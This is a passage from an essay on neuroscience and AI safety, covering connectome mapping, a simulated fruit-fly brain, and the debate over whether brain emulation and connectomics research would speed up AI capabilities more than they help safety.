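The alternative is to start from the physics of neurons and a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections. To make this map, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices usually less than 100 nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the pictures and traces every neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the tracing, because one wrong join can attach a branch to the wrong cell.

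The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 145,000 including its nerve cord, a mouse 70 million and a person 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of mapping and recording in 2025:

| Animal | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Fruit fly | A female's brain; a male's brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
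| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny samples, in patients |

The mouse sample is about 0.2 percent of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

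Cost is the main obstacle to going further. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a similar 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse connectome and $7–21 billion for proofreading it. Mineault and colleagues extend the Wellcome figures to a human brain and get $20–59 trillion.

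Those estimates assume that people will keep doing the proofreading. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it has already cut the cost of proofreading a cubic-millimetre sample to about the cost of imaging it. Another idea is to give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell. Researchers would swell the tissue to make small details visible, then read the barcodes with light microscopes. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for a mouse connectome made this way, plus $10 million for equipment. They think a human connectome could cost under $1 billion and take under ten years. Both figures depend on barcodes replacing proofreaders, which researchers have so far shown only in proofs of concept.

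### Flies in virtual bodies

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* that used the finished map of the fly brain to simulate the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

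In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the virtual fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. The company called this the first embodied whole brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. It also notes that Eon had published the code for the fly's brain but not for the connection to the body.

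The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the team instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in an existing model of a fly's body. Some of the lifelike movement therefore comes from that model. The simulated synapses also never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories. Press reports give the simulation's accuracy as 91 or 95 percent, but the published research behind it concerned feeding and grooming, a small part of what flies do.

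The map of the male fly includes the nerve cord, so it should help to fill the gap between brain and muscle. Its release in 2026 prompted amateurs to make simulated fly brains play video games and trade cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of these demonstrations don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single song and hardly used what it saw.

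### Why a connectome does not fix behaviour

Most connectomes show which neurons connect, but not how strongly. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, which fires when its input reaches 1.

| Strength of A's connection | Strength of B's connection | C fires when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | A and B both fire |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | either fires |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | A fires and B doesn't |

Each row has the same wiring diagram, but C computes something different. The size of a synapse is a clue to its strength, and the type of cell often shows whether a connection excites or inhibits. Mineault and colleagues warn that these relations vary a lot and that nobody has worked them out for most types of brain cell.

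A wiring diagram also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread through tissue and change how whole circuits respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, some signals travel outside the synapses and reach neurons that the wiring diagram would not predict. To learn, an emulation also needs the rules by which connections change with experience. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may matter as well.

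This helps explain why sceptics can still complain that there is "no convincing digital worm", even though researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) acknowledges this complaint in its online guide. Computer models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but not the whole animal. The guide also describes the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over ten years, later took up related goals.

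Shiu's fly model, however, got the feeding circuits right even though it used synapse counts as a rough measure of connection strength and applied one simple rule to every neuron. Wiring may be most of what matters for an innate reflex. A person's memories and loyalties are learned, so they presumably depend much more on the exact connection strengths, which a scan doesn't show.

Recording every neuron would supply much of the missing information, but this probably won't be possible in mammals for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to collect the full set of data in worms, flies and young zebrafish, including what happens when researchers switch particular neurons on or off, and use it to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. They would then apply what they learned to mammals. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether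 rules learned from a fly will hold in a human cortex.

Computing power is less of a problem, at least for simple neurons. Researchers have simulated networks as large as the human brain, although without its real wiring. The computation needed rises quickly as the neurons become more detailed. Mineault and colleagues report that simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 hours on a processor core. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of a human brain would take around 900 million core-hours. Researchers don't yet know how much of that detail is necessary. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

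Most brain models leave out neuromodulation, which carries many of the brain's reward signals, and many leave out learning. An emulation with these gaps could see and speak correctly while its motives were slightly wrong, and a conversation with it might not reveal the fault.

### Minds made of readable programs

Mineault and colleagues also propose a way to model human thinking without copying brain tissue. Cognitive scientists have long written small programs that model how people think, with separate modules for functions such as perception, memory and planning. Many are probabilistic programs, which can run forwards to generate behaviour or backwards to infer the beliefs and goals that would explain it. Because the modules are separate, people can check each one, which is much harder in an ordinary neural network. But experts have had to write these programs by hand, and each covers only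 a narrow task. Mineault and colleagues propose automating this work by training one large model to predict people's behaviour across many experiments, a second to turn that behaviour into readable programs, and a third to run the programs efficiently. The first model looks the most achievable, since researchers have already fine-tuned a language model on 160 psychology tasks and used it to predict people's choices. The safety benefit depends on the second model, because a model that only predicts behaviour is as opaque as any other network. The predictive model would also learn people's biases, and the programs would reproduce those biases unless somebody found and removed them.

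### The most valuable option and the least feasible?

According to the roadmap, a workshop judged emulation to be potentially the most impactful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety but the least technically feasible. The source is a blog post by Thiergart and Norman (2023), *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours, sorted their ideas into six groups, and split into breakout rooms. Each room ranked the six groups on one quality, such as feasibility or impact. Nobody chose the room for cost, so the organisers did that ranking themselves.

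Thiergart and Norman's text is more cautious than the roadmap's summary. They report that the approaches with the most impact were generally also the least feasible and the slowest. They say of emulation only that participants agreed it was among the most uncertain approaches. The roadmap's stronger wording probably comes from their charts of the individual rankings.

Participants were told to rank impact as if each approach were certain to succeed, and to ignore how long it would take. They ranked feasibility as if good enough brain technology already existed, which sets aside much of the difficulty of emulation. Rankings also don't show the size of a difference. The workshop's rankings would fit emulation being worth 10 with a 5 percent chance of success, and an alternative being worth either 2 or 0.5 with a 50 percent chance. Emulation would be a worse bet than the alternative worth 2,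 but a better one than the alternative worth 0.5.

The low ranking for feasibility has better evidence behind it than the high ranking for impact. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, about the 2025 report that one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. The impact ranking lacks comparable support because nobody has yet emulated any animal well enough to check whether its temperament survives copying.

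## Could this research speed up dangerous AI more than it helps safety?

An emulation project that ran out of money halfway would still leave behind working models of parts of a brain, which AI developers could use to build more capable systems. This would be capability spillover, where research meant for safety also advances what AI can do. Every proposal in the roadmap carries some risk of it, because discoveries about how people see or learn are useful to anyone trying to build a machine that does the same.

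Spillover from brain research into AI isn't always harmful. Research that helps a car find its lane in the snow probably does little to bring dangerous AI closer. But a learning rule that let machines master any new subject as quickly as people do could be dangerous, because companies might use it to build very powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them.

### How results and people reach AI companies

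Research on the brain's learning algorithms is probably the most worrying. Nobody knows exactly how the cortex learns so much from so little experience. If neuroscientists worked it out and published the answer, AI companies could start trying it the same week.

Companies could also borrow the brain's architecture. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the paper from the National Science Foundation's 2025 workshop, recommends hierarchical designs and "sparse event-driven computation", in which units compute only when something changes. Such designs should save power, and a company that spends less on each computation can afford to train a larger model.

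Investors will pay for AI that learns from less data, whatever the source of the method, including a safety project. In Florida, a learner needs 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to qualify for a driving licence, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. No AI system learns to drive from so little practice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that a laboratory less than a year old raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power.

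People also carry knowledge between the fields. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. If a grant pays for a neuroscientist to learn machine learning for safety research, an AI company may later hire that neuroscientist, since it can usually offer a much higher salary than a university.

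The effects of prestige are harder to trace. Byrnes complains that almost everyone he can think of who is working on a more powerful successor to language models describes the work in safety-sounding words such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere but wrong. If he's right, a funder can't screen out capability research by asking applicants about their motives, and a respected roadmap that lists robustness as a safety goal makes screening harder.

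### Which safety gains are also products?

Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that help safety "while not drastically increasing capability," but this is a loose standard. Because it is only a preference, a proposal can fail to meet it and stay on their list, and a proposal that moderately increases capability still meets it. Their summary table lists the safety problem that each of the eight proposals addresses, but not the proposal's effect on capability. They concede that some ways of studying and copying the brain could increase risk, and they respond by proposing to copy it selectively.

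One way to fill in the missing column is to ask whether a company with no interest in safety would want the result. The answers below are rough judgments.

| Proposal | Would such a company want it? | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Yes, for cars, robots and cameras | Mostly better vision |
| Embodied digital twins | Yes, for robots | Better control of movement |
| Biophysically detailed models | Not the model itself, but perhaps the learning rules inside it | Possibly large |
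| Better cognitive architectures | Yes, for planning and for learning from few examples | Possibly large |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Only if it beats cheaper data | Small so far |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Yes, if it produces more general agents | Possibly large |
| Inferring the brain's loss functions | Yes for curiosity, mostly no for compassion | Depends on the drive |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Yes, for finding and fixing faults | Modest |

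Gains in capability and safety are hard to separate. For example, the workshop paper describes brittle learning as a capability gap, and the roadmap describes it as a safety problem. Learning from few examples also belongs to both categories. AligNet made vision models better at it, an improvement any developer would like.

Resistance to deliberate attacks has less commercial appeal, because it tends to take more computing power or reduce accuracy on images that haven't been tampered with. A company that isn't worried about attackers has good reason to do without it. This limits how much the research could speed up dangerous AI, but also how much it helps safety, since a developer in a hurry won't adopt a defence that makes the product worse unless customers or the law require it.

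Byrnes suggests a stricter test. Suppose a safety researcher discovers something that every safe AGI will need. The discovery is worth publishing if developers could build AGI without it. But if every AGI needs it, someone will have to discover it before AGI arrives, so publishing it now adds little to safety and brings AGI nearer.

Several of the roadmap's goals do badly on this test. A system that fails on anything unfamiliar isn't generally intelligent yet, and neither is one that can't work out what a speaker means, so developers will have to solve those problems anyway. Solving them early still has some value, because people already rely on brittle systems and would be safer with better ones. Research on the origins of kindness does much better on the test, because Byrnes doesn't think intelligence requires social instincts.

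Some critics object that research passing the test may be harmless because it avoids the hard part of the problem. They argue that a mind's goals can shift as it learns and rethinks its own concepts, and that predicting which goals will survive requires understanding how intelligence works. Research on innate drives would then leave the central question open. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high, since people can't guarantee what their grandchildren will value either, but they can try to raise them with a good disposition.

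### What AI has taken from neuroscience

If brain research had often produced sudden jumps in AI, the danger would be obvious. The history is slower and more tangled than that.

Convolution is the best-known idea that AI has borrowed from neuroscience. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture, then combines the results in later layers. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of this general kind, with two types of unit modelled on cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. The idea became dominant in computer vision only after 2012, when a much larger version called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. That was more than fifty years after the first cat experiments, and engineers had supplied the training method,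 the pictures and the hardware.

Experience replay is a weaker example. The system stores its past experiences and trains on them again in random order, so that it learns more from each one and the latest don't have too much influence. DeepMind used it in the Deep Q-Networks that learned to play Atari games, and its researchers compared it to the way a rat's hippocampus replays recent activity during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had described the technique in 1992 as a way to speed up learning in robots, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats.

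Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the reward prediction error, has passed between neuroscience and AI several times. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' experiments with conditioned animals. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the same kind of error. AI researchers later found that game-playing programs did better when they predicted a range of possible rewards instead of an average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard applied that idea from AI to neuroscience, and reported signs that dopamine neurons in mice do the same thing.

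According to Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, engineers usually solve a hard problem first, and neuroscientists then use the solution to think about brains. He regards the word "neural" in AI as a leftover from the 1940s and 1950s. Renato Duarte's citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) supports a milder version of this view. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte finds the connection real and growing, but narrow, and judges that the workings of AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

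Sutton's own explanation for this is what he calls the bitter lesson. Over the history of AI, general methods that exploit more computing power have usually beaten attempts to build in human ways of thinking. Transformer reports that making models bigger still works well, and that there is little hard evidence it will stop. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that digital computers can easily perform operations that biological networks can't, and that AI on such machines advances at the pace of computing hardware while neuroscience advances slowly.

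This evidence suggests that the average neuroscience paper does very little to speed up AI. It is weaker evidence about the roadmap's proposals, several of which call for far more brain data than anyone has had. Perhaps few ideas have reached AI because neuroscientists have understood so little about how the brain computes. An idea can also be impractical for decades until the right hardware exists, as convolution was. The introduction to The Transmitter's interview with Sussillo, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, but that neuroscience may have insights to offer AI in the long term.

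### What the field is aiming for

Neuroscientists who want funding have described the record more generously. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), Sussillo and 26 other researchers called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and concluded that "to accelerate progress in AI, we must invest in fundamental research in NeuroAI". Three of the 27, Anthony Zador, Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias, later co-wrote the safety roadmap.

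This isn't dishonest, since a person can believe that brain research makes AI both more capable and safer, and many of the authors probably do. But a safety funder who accepts the 2022 argument about neuroscience's influence on AI can't assume that it will affect only safety.

The National Science Foundation's workshop in Arlington, Virginia, from 27 to 29 August 2025 is good evidence of what the wider field wants, since all three gaps on its agenda (physical skill, learning and efficiency) are gaps in capability. The participants borrow remedies from biology, including designing a robot's body together with its controller, learning by predicting the results of one's own actions, and using signals like the brain's neuromodulators to regulate learning over several timescales. They list ethics among the institutional conditions for the programme, alongside training and access to hardware.

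The participants did consider risks. The January 2026 version of *NeuroAI and Beyond* appends two analyses, by researchers and trainees, of NeuroAI's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The main text still advocates NeuroAI because it could improve the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms. Zador also helped draft the later version, so again some of the same people are proposing both safety research and capability research.

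Companies are now looking for such results directly. Flourish, a startup that builds AI models inspired by the brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Flourish wants models that use much less power, and estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain does. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, quoting a Wired report, describes a longer-term plan for neuroscientists and AI researchers to find the brain's core algorithm together and build systems that never stop learning.

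Flourish may fail, as most startups do, but its existence makes the history of convolution less reassuring. It took more than thirty years before somebody had enough data and hardware to exploit Fukushima's idea. If someone made a discovery about cortical learning today, a well-funded company would already be waiting to use it.

### Half of a brain emulation

The argument about spillover is most developed for whole brain emulation. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* gives two objections to working on it. The first is that an emulation is a form of transformative AI, so faster research brings transformative AI sooner, which could be very dangerous. The second is that people could use the same technology to build less safe kinds of AI.

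The second objection has a stronger version, which holds that emulation research does more harm than good by default. It grants that a complete emulation of a decent person would be extremely valuable, perhaps valuable enough to justify its considerable risks. The trouble lies in what comes before it:

1. Researchers won't jump from nothing to a whole human brain. Some parts and processes are much easier to measure than others, so they will succeed with the easy ones first.
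2. They will therefore produce partial emulations, or at least the tools to make them. A partial emulation is a working copy of anything that helps to make brains powerful. It needn't talk or think, and a very accurate model of how one neuron changes over days might qualify.
3. AI developers are better equipped than anyone else to turn such a component into a more capable system, and they don't need the rest of the brain.
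4. The project is therefore harmful when it has solved anywhere between about 5 and 95 percent of the problem, and helpful only near the end. Most projects that make real progress will stop somewhere in between.

Trying to avoid the middle stage by using machine learning to fill the gaps in the data would make matters worse, on this argument, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be human in the relevant ways. The resulting system would have a brain's abilities but not the human thinking that was the reason to trust them. It might act like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away as its artificial learning rules changed how it thought.

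Another way to reduce this risk is to copy only the fast electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slow changes behind learning. The learning rules would then stay secret. But an emulation that can't form new memories or concepts would be of little use for anything that takes longer than a minute, and language models are already available for short tasks. Keeping all the work inside one secure project until it is finished also seems unlikely to succeed, given how many people and years it would take.

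The argument's weakest point is the third step. Engineers already know every connection strength and every activation inside a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. Researchers with an accurate copy of a piece of cortex might understand it no better than engineers understand language models. Emulation researchers could also start with flies and mice, whose brains are too limited to be dangerous, and check the copies against living animals. But a developer could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other network. Nobody knows whether that would produce anything better than existing AI.

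Some defenders say the leak hardly matters because AI companies are making rapid progress without studying brains. If governments ban that progress, the problem goes away, and if they don't, the companies will reach dangerous AI first. But this reply undermines the reason for building an emulation. The plan depends on a human mind on a computer being able to do something decisive that other AI systems can't yet do. In that case, researchers must have put the missing ability on a computer before they completed the emulation, and others could have copied it. A ban doesn't remove the danger either, since emulation research would then be one of the few legal ways to discover new learning algorithms.

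The conclusion would change if emulations that leave out learning proved both easy to build and useful, or if developers found partial emulations much harder to exploit than the argument assumes. It would also change if a company like Flourish worked out the brain's algorithms first. There would then be few secrets left for emulation research to leak, and it could make sense to race to complete a human emulation before the company finished its own system.

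Mapping the brain's wiring may be an exception too. Byrnes weakly agrees that a project described only as "whole brain emulation" is more likely than not to be harmful. But a wiring map, or connectome, shows the brain at a single moment, and he expects it to add little to what thousands of studies already show about how the cortex learns. He thinks it would teach researchers much more about innate drives. His opponents doubt that funders can reliably identify such exceptions, because people have often backed work they expected to improve safety a lot and speed up AI a little, and it mostly sped up AI. Byrnes answers that this history is a reason to examine each argument sceptically, but not to reject them all without reading them.

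### Would it be safer to keep discoveries private?

Cognitive scientists in AI safety raised a similar worry about their own work as early as 2022. If AGI will resemble the brain, safety researchers could learn what to prepare for by studying the brain. But many more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so more people could use the same insight to advance capabilities. The worry rests on the principle of differential progress, which is that one should speed up work that reduces risk relative to work that increases it.

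Some people argue that if brain-like AGI is likely, safety researchers need to understand it before mainstream AI researchers do, and that avoiding the subject would waste their head start. People have also suggested that safety researchers could share a discovery only with each other, or could publish only safety work that assumes somebody will eventually build a design, without explaining why it would be powerful.

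A theorist can keep an idea secret more easily than a laboratory can hide a recording project. Neuroscientists build careers on publishing, and they deposit data in open archives for others to analyse. The large coordinated projects in the roadmap would involve many institutions and run for years. A funder could ask for some results to stay private, but should assume that anything important will get out.

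### Does it help that neuroscience is slow?

One common reassurance is that brain research moves too slowly to affect AI much. A simple model shows why this can't settle the matter:

net effect = R × (s × V − c × H)

R is relevance, the chance that the research affects powerful AI at all. If it does, a share s of its influence goes to safety and a share c goes to capability. V is the value of the safety gain, and H is the harm from faster capability progress. All the numbers below are invented, with s = 0.3, c = 0.7 and V = 10.

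| Relevance R | Harm H | s × V − c × H | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.005 |

Cutting relevance from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the net effect ten times smaller but doesn't change whether it is helpful or harmful. Raising the harm from 3 to 5 does change it, from helpful to harmful. So anyone who says neuroscience is too slow to be dangerous must also accept that it is too slow to do much good. Likewise, a critic who calls the research useless can't consistently call it a serious threat.

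Brain emulation may also be more dangerous in the scenario where it would be most useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. By its reasoning, most of the value of investing in them now comes from a narrow scenario in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. But a leaked partial emulation would do more damage during a moratorium than today, because AI developers would have fewer other ways to make progress.

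The model does leave out one important possibility, which is that the research might be fast enough for one purpose and too slow for the other. To allow for this, one can give safety and capability a separate relevance each:

net effect = R₁ × s × V − R₂ × c × H

The argument against emulation is that R₁ is much smaller than R₂, because only the safety benefit needs a finished brain emulation. With R₁ = 0.02, R₂ = 0.10 and H = 3, the net effect is 0.06 − 0.21, or −0.15. The reverse may be true of interpretability, since a method for checking models can be useful long before anyone understands how the cortex learns. Swapping the values of R₁ and R₂ gives 0.30 − 0.042, or about 0.26. Defenders of a project therefore need to show that its safety benefits require less understanding of the brain than its dangerous uses do, and calling neuroscience slow in general doesn't show this.

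## Which parts of neuroscience would help safety most and capabilities least?

Differential technology development applies the idea of differential progress to technology. It means trying to develop protective inventions before dangerous ones, which can help even when nobody can prevent the dangerous ones.

In 2023 Byrnes applied this idea to brain mapping in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He warned that such forecasts are deeply uncertain and hoped only to do better than chance. The argument depends on his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It goes like this:

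1. Researchers should understand the steering subsystem first, ideally long before the learning subsystem. By the time anyone could build a brain-like AGI, they would then know how to give it something like human compassion.
2. The reverse order is dangerous. People would be experimenting with learning algorithms powerful enough for AGI, and even those who wanted a compassionate system wouldn't know how to make one.
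3. Neuroscience is heading for the reverse order. Byrnes says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem. The cortex is also easier to understand, because its design is fairly uniform.
4. A wiring map of the cortex mainly records what an animal has learned. It is like the trained weights of a neural network, which reveal only indirectly how the training worked.
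5. A wiring map of the hypothalamus and brainstem shows the innate circuits themselves. There are hundreds of them, each with its own job, and researchers usually trace them only when they matter for a well-studied disease such as obesity.
6. Better connectomics would therefore help a lot with the steering subsystem and only slightly with the learning subsystem.

In a 2026 discussion, Byrnes said that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that specialist laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it wouldn't show which group produces compassion.

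His list of research priorities, revised in January 2026, follows the same order. He gives five stars out of five to research on how human social instincts work and three to checking his own claims about the brain. He gives a negative rating to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because he wants people to know how to use a brain-like AGI safely before anyone can build one.

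### Could a map of the cortex reveal how it learns?

A single map of a brain can't show which rule governs changes in its connections. Suppose a synapse starts at a strength of zero, the maximum is 1, and a scan later finds it at 0.75. Under one possible rule, the strength rises by 0.25 each time the two neurons fire together, so they have fired together three times. Under another, each joint firing closes half the remaining gap to the maximum, so they have fired together twice. The scan fits both rules because it doesn't record the number of joint firings. The next one would distinguish the rules, since it would raise the strength to 1 under the first and 0.875 under the second, but it can't be observed because the scan destroyed the brain.

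*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supports Byrnes here. To work out the brain's learning rules, researchers need to know how each type of neuron, in a given state, changes after particular inputs. Existing methods can't follow individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days at the necessary resolution. The most direct alternative is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure their molecules at set times. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million for a million such measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. A funder can pay for wiring maps without paying for these measurements.

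Still, wiring can help explain a learning circuit. Mineault and colleagues list the mushroom body, where flies learn associations, among the circuits that connectomics has helped explain. Researchers could also compare maps of young and old animals, or trained and untrained ones, to see what learning changes on average. Newer methods label molecules as well as mapping wiring. Byrnes would like them used on the hypothalamus, but the same methods could show other researchers which molecules sit at synapses in the cortex.

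His second reason for expecting little harm is that small studies have already measured most of what a large map would show about the cortex. Researchers have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone, and have mapped a cubic millimetre of it. His claim is plausible for the repeated local circuit in mice, but less reassuring for the human cortex, which researchers know in much less detail and which may differ in ways that matter. The fourth step of his argument therefore holds for a single map but weakens as maps get cheaper, and making them cheaper is the purpose of the research.

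### Can anyone keep the tool away from the cortex?

A microscope that can trace the hypothalamus can also trace the cortex, and Marblestone and Payne don't try to separate the two in their plan, which Byrnes says he helped with. They propose a five-year, $150 million programme to map five whole brains and publish everything. They put the steering subsystem first in one respect, by labelling reward circuits in the third year. But they also want an online viewer that any AI laboratory can search, and in the fifth year they would open the facility to outside users who cover its costs and could presumably bring any tissue they liked.

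Marblestone and Payne also list benefits beyond safety, including a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips that work somewhat like brains. Such benefits may help persuade Congress, but more efficient computation is a capability gain. Jain and Lichtman (2026), also experts in connectomics, expect AI to help turn wiring maps into sophisticated simulations of neural circuits, and to find the subtle wiring differences behind neurological and psychiatric diseases.

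Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave out their long connections to the rest of the brain. On Byrnes's theory, innate drives depend on predictors that take activity in the cortex as input, so a partial map would miss part of what researchers were looking for. Whole brain emulation would also require a map of the cortex. Byrnes thinks that if researchers had whole human connectomes before anybody understood the brain's learning algorithms, emulation might arrive at almost the same time as other brain-like AGI, or even, with great secrecy and luck, a few years earlier.

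His case therefore has to depend on the claim that a cortical map would teach AI developers little they couldn't learn elsewhere, rather than on keeping the tool away from the cortex.

### Would animal brains be enough?

Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so he would prefer human data. But the first complete mammalian brain maps will almost certainly come from small animals.

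Marblestone and Payne want to reduce the problem by mapping the brains of species with very different social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (highly territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). Circuits common to all five brains would probably be old and basic, and might exist in people. Differences could be informative too. If voles have a connection that mice lack, researchers could block it and see whether the voles still form pairs.

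This comparison could explain attachment, parental care and perhaps some forms of sympathy. It is less likely to explain why people feel guilty about breaking a promise or want a stranger's admiration. Five brains are also a very small sample, and with only one vole, researchers couldn't tell whether an unusual connection belongs to the species or to that individual.

The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, so mapping it would be a far smaller job than mapping the whole human brain. Researchers could look there for counterparts of circuits they had already tested in animals. But they couldn't check what a circuit does by switching it off in healthy people, so some of the inference from animals to people would remain a guess.

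### Does the order matter if AI comes from language models?

When Byrnes made his argument in 2023, he expected language models to plateau before they could radically transform the world. He discussed why brain-inspired methods might still be the most plausible route to AGI in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* in April 2025. Language models have meanwhile kept improving quickly.

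If companies build AGI without help from neuroscience, neuroscience research poses less risk and offers less safety benefit. They won't need the cortex's learning algorithm, so a leak matters less, and a system built on different principles may have no obvious place for a human social drive. One participant in the 2026 discussion drew roughly this conclusion, doubting that connectomics would do much for capabilities or alignment while other AI was progressing so fast.

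It still makes sense to want neuroscientists to find a reward for compassion before they find a rule for learning from few experiences, because the learning rule is dangerous and would spread more easily. A company could add the rule to a language model and would have a commercial reason to do so. Developers could also use better rewards when training language models by reinforcement, but a reward for compassion would appeal mainly to those who already cared about safety.

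### How much risk is worth taking?

The critic who thinks emulation research is harmful by default accepts Byrnes's exception for connectomics only "a little bit". This critic agrees that a project limited to connectomics wouldn't produce an emulation by itself, and isn't sure whether it would help AI developers. But the critic argues that if such work never contributes to a faithful human emulation, it loses much of its promised value, and if it does contribute, it will probably help people make powerful partial copies first. The critic therefore worries about publishing even a mouse connectome.

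Byrnes replies that emulating something without understanding it isn't much of a threat. He also thinks the danger lies in how a brain works out something new, not in what it already knows, since language models are already very good at using existing knowledge. He admits that even his ideal connectomics project might bring AGI closer, but he considers the chance low enough to accept because the project is fairly likely to teach researchers something important about alignment.

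Byrnes and the critic disagree partly about the value of delay. The critic thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and wants strong social and legal pressure to postpone it further. Byrnes puts the chance of it taking that long somewhat below half and doesn't expect a lasting worldwide halt. As a rough illustration, the critic wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years to raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points.

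One can put this as a simple condition. Let a be the number of percentage points by which a project raises the chance of success, b the number of years by which it brings AGI closer, and v the value of a year's delay in percentage points. The project is worth doing if

a > b × v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project adds half a point and brings AGI one month closer. If a year of delay is worth 2 points, losing a month subtracts about 0.17 points, so the project is worthwhile. If the project brings AGI six months closer, the lost time subtracts 1 point, and the project isn't worthwhile. Better evidence about what cortical maps reveal would help settle b, but people who agree on b could still disagree about v.

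### The eight proposals compared

The same question applies to every proposal in the roadmap. The ratings below are judgments. "Evidence" means evidence that the proposal makes AI systems safer, not that the science is good.

| Proposal | Safety problem | Evidence | Likely capability gain | Likely first users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance | Moderate | Modest | AI companies |
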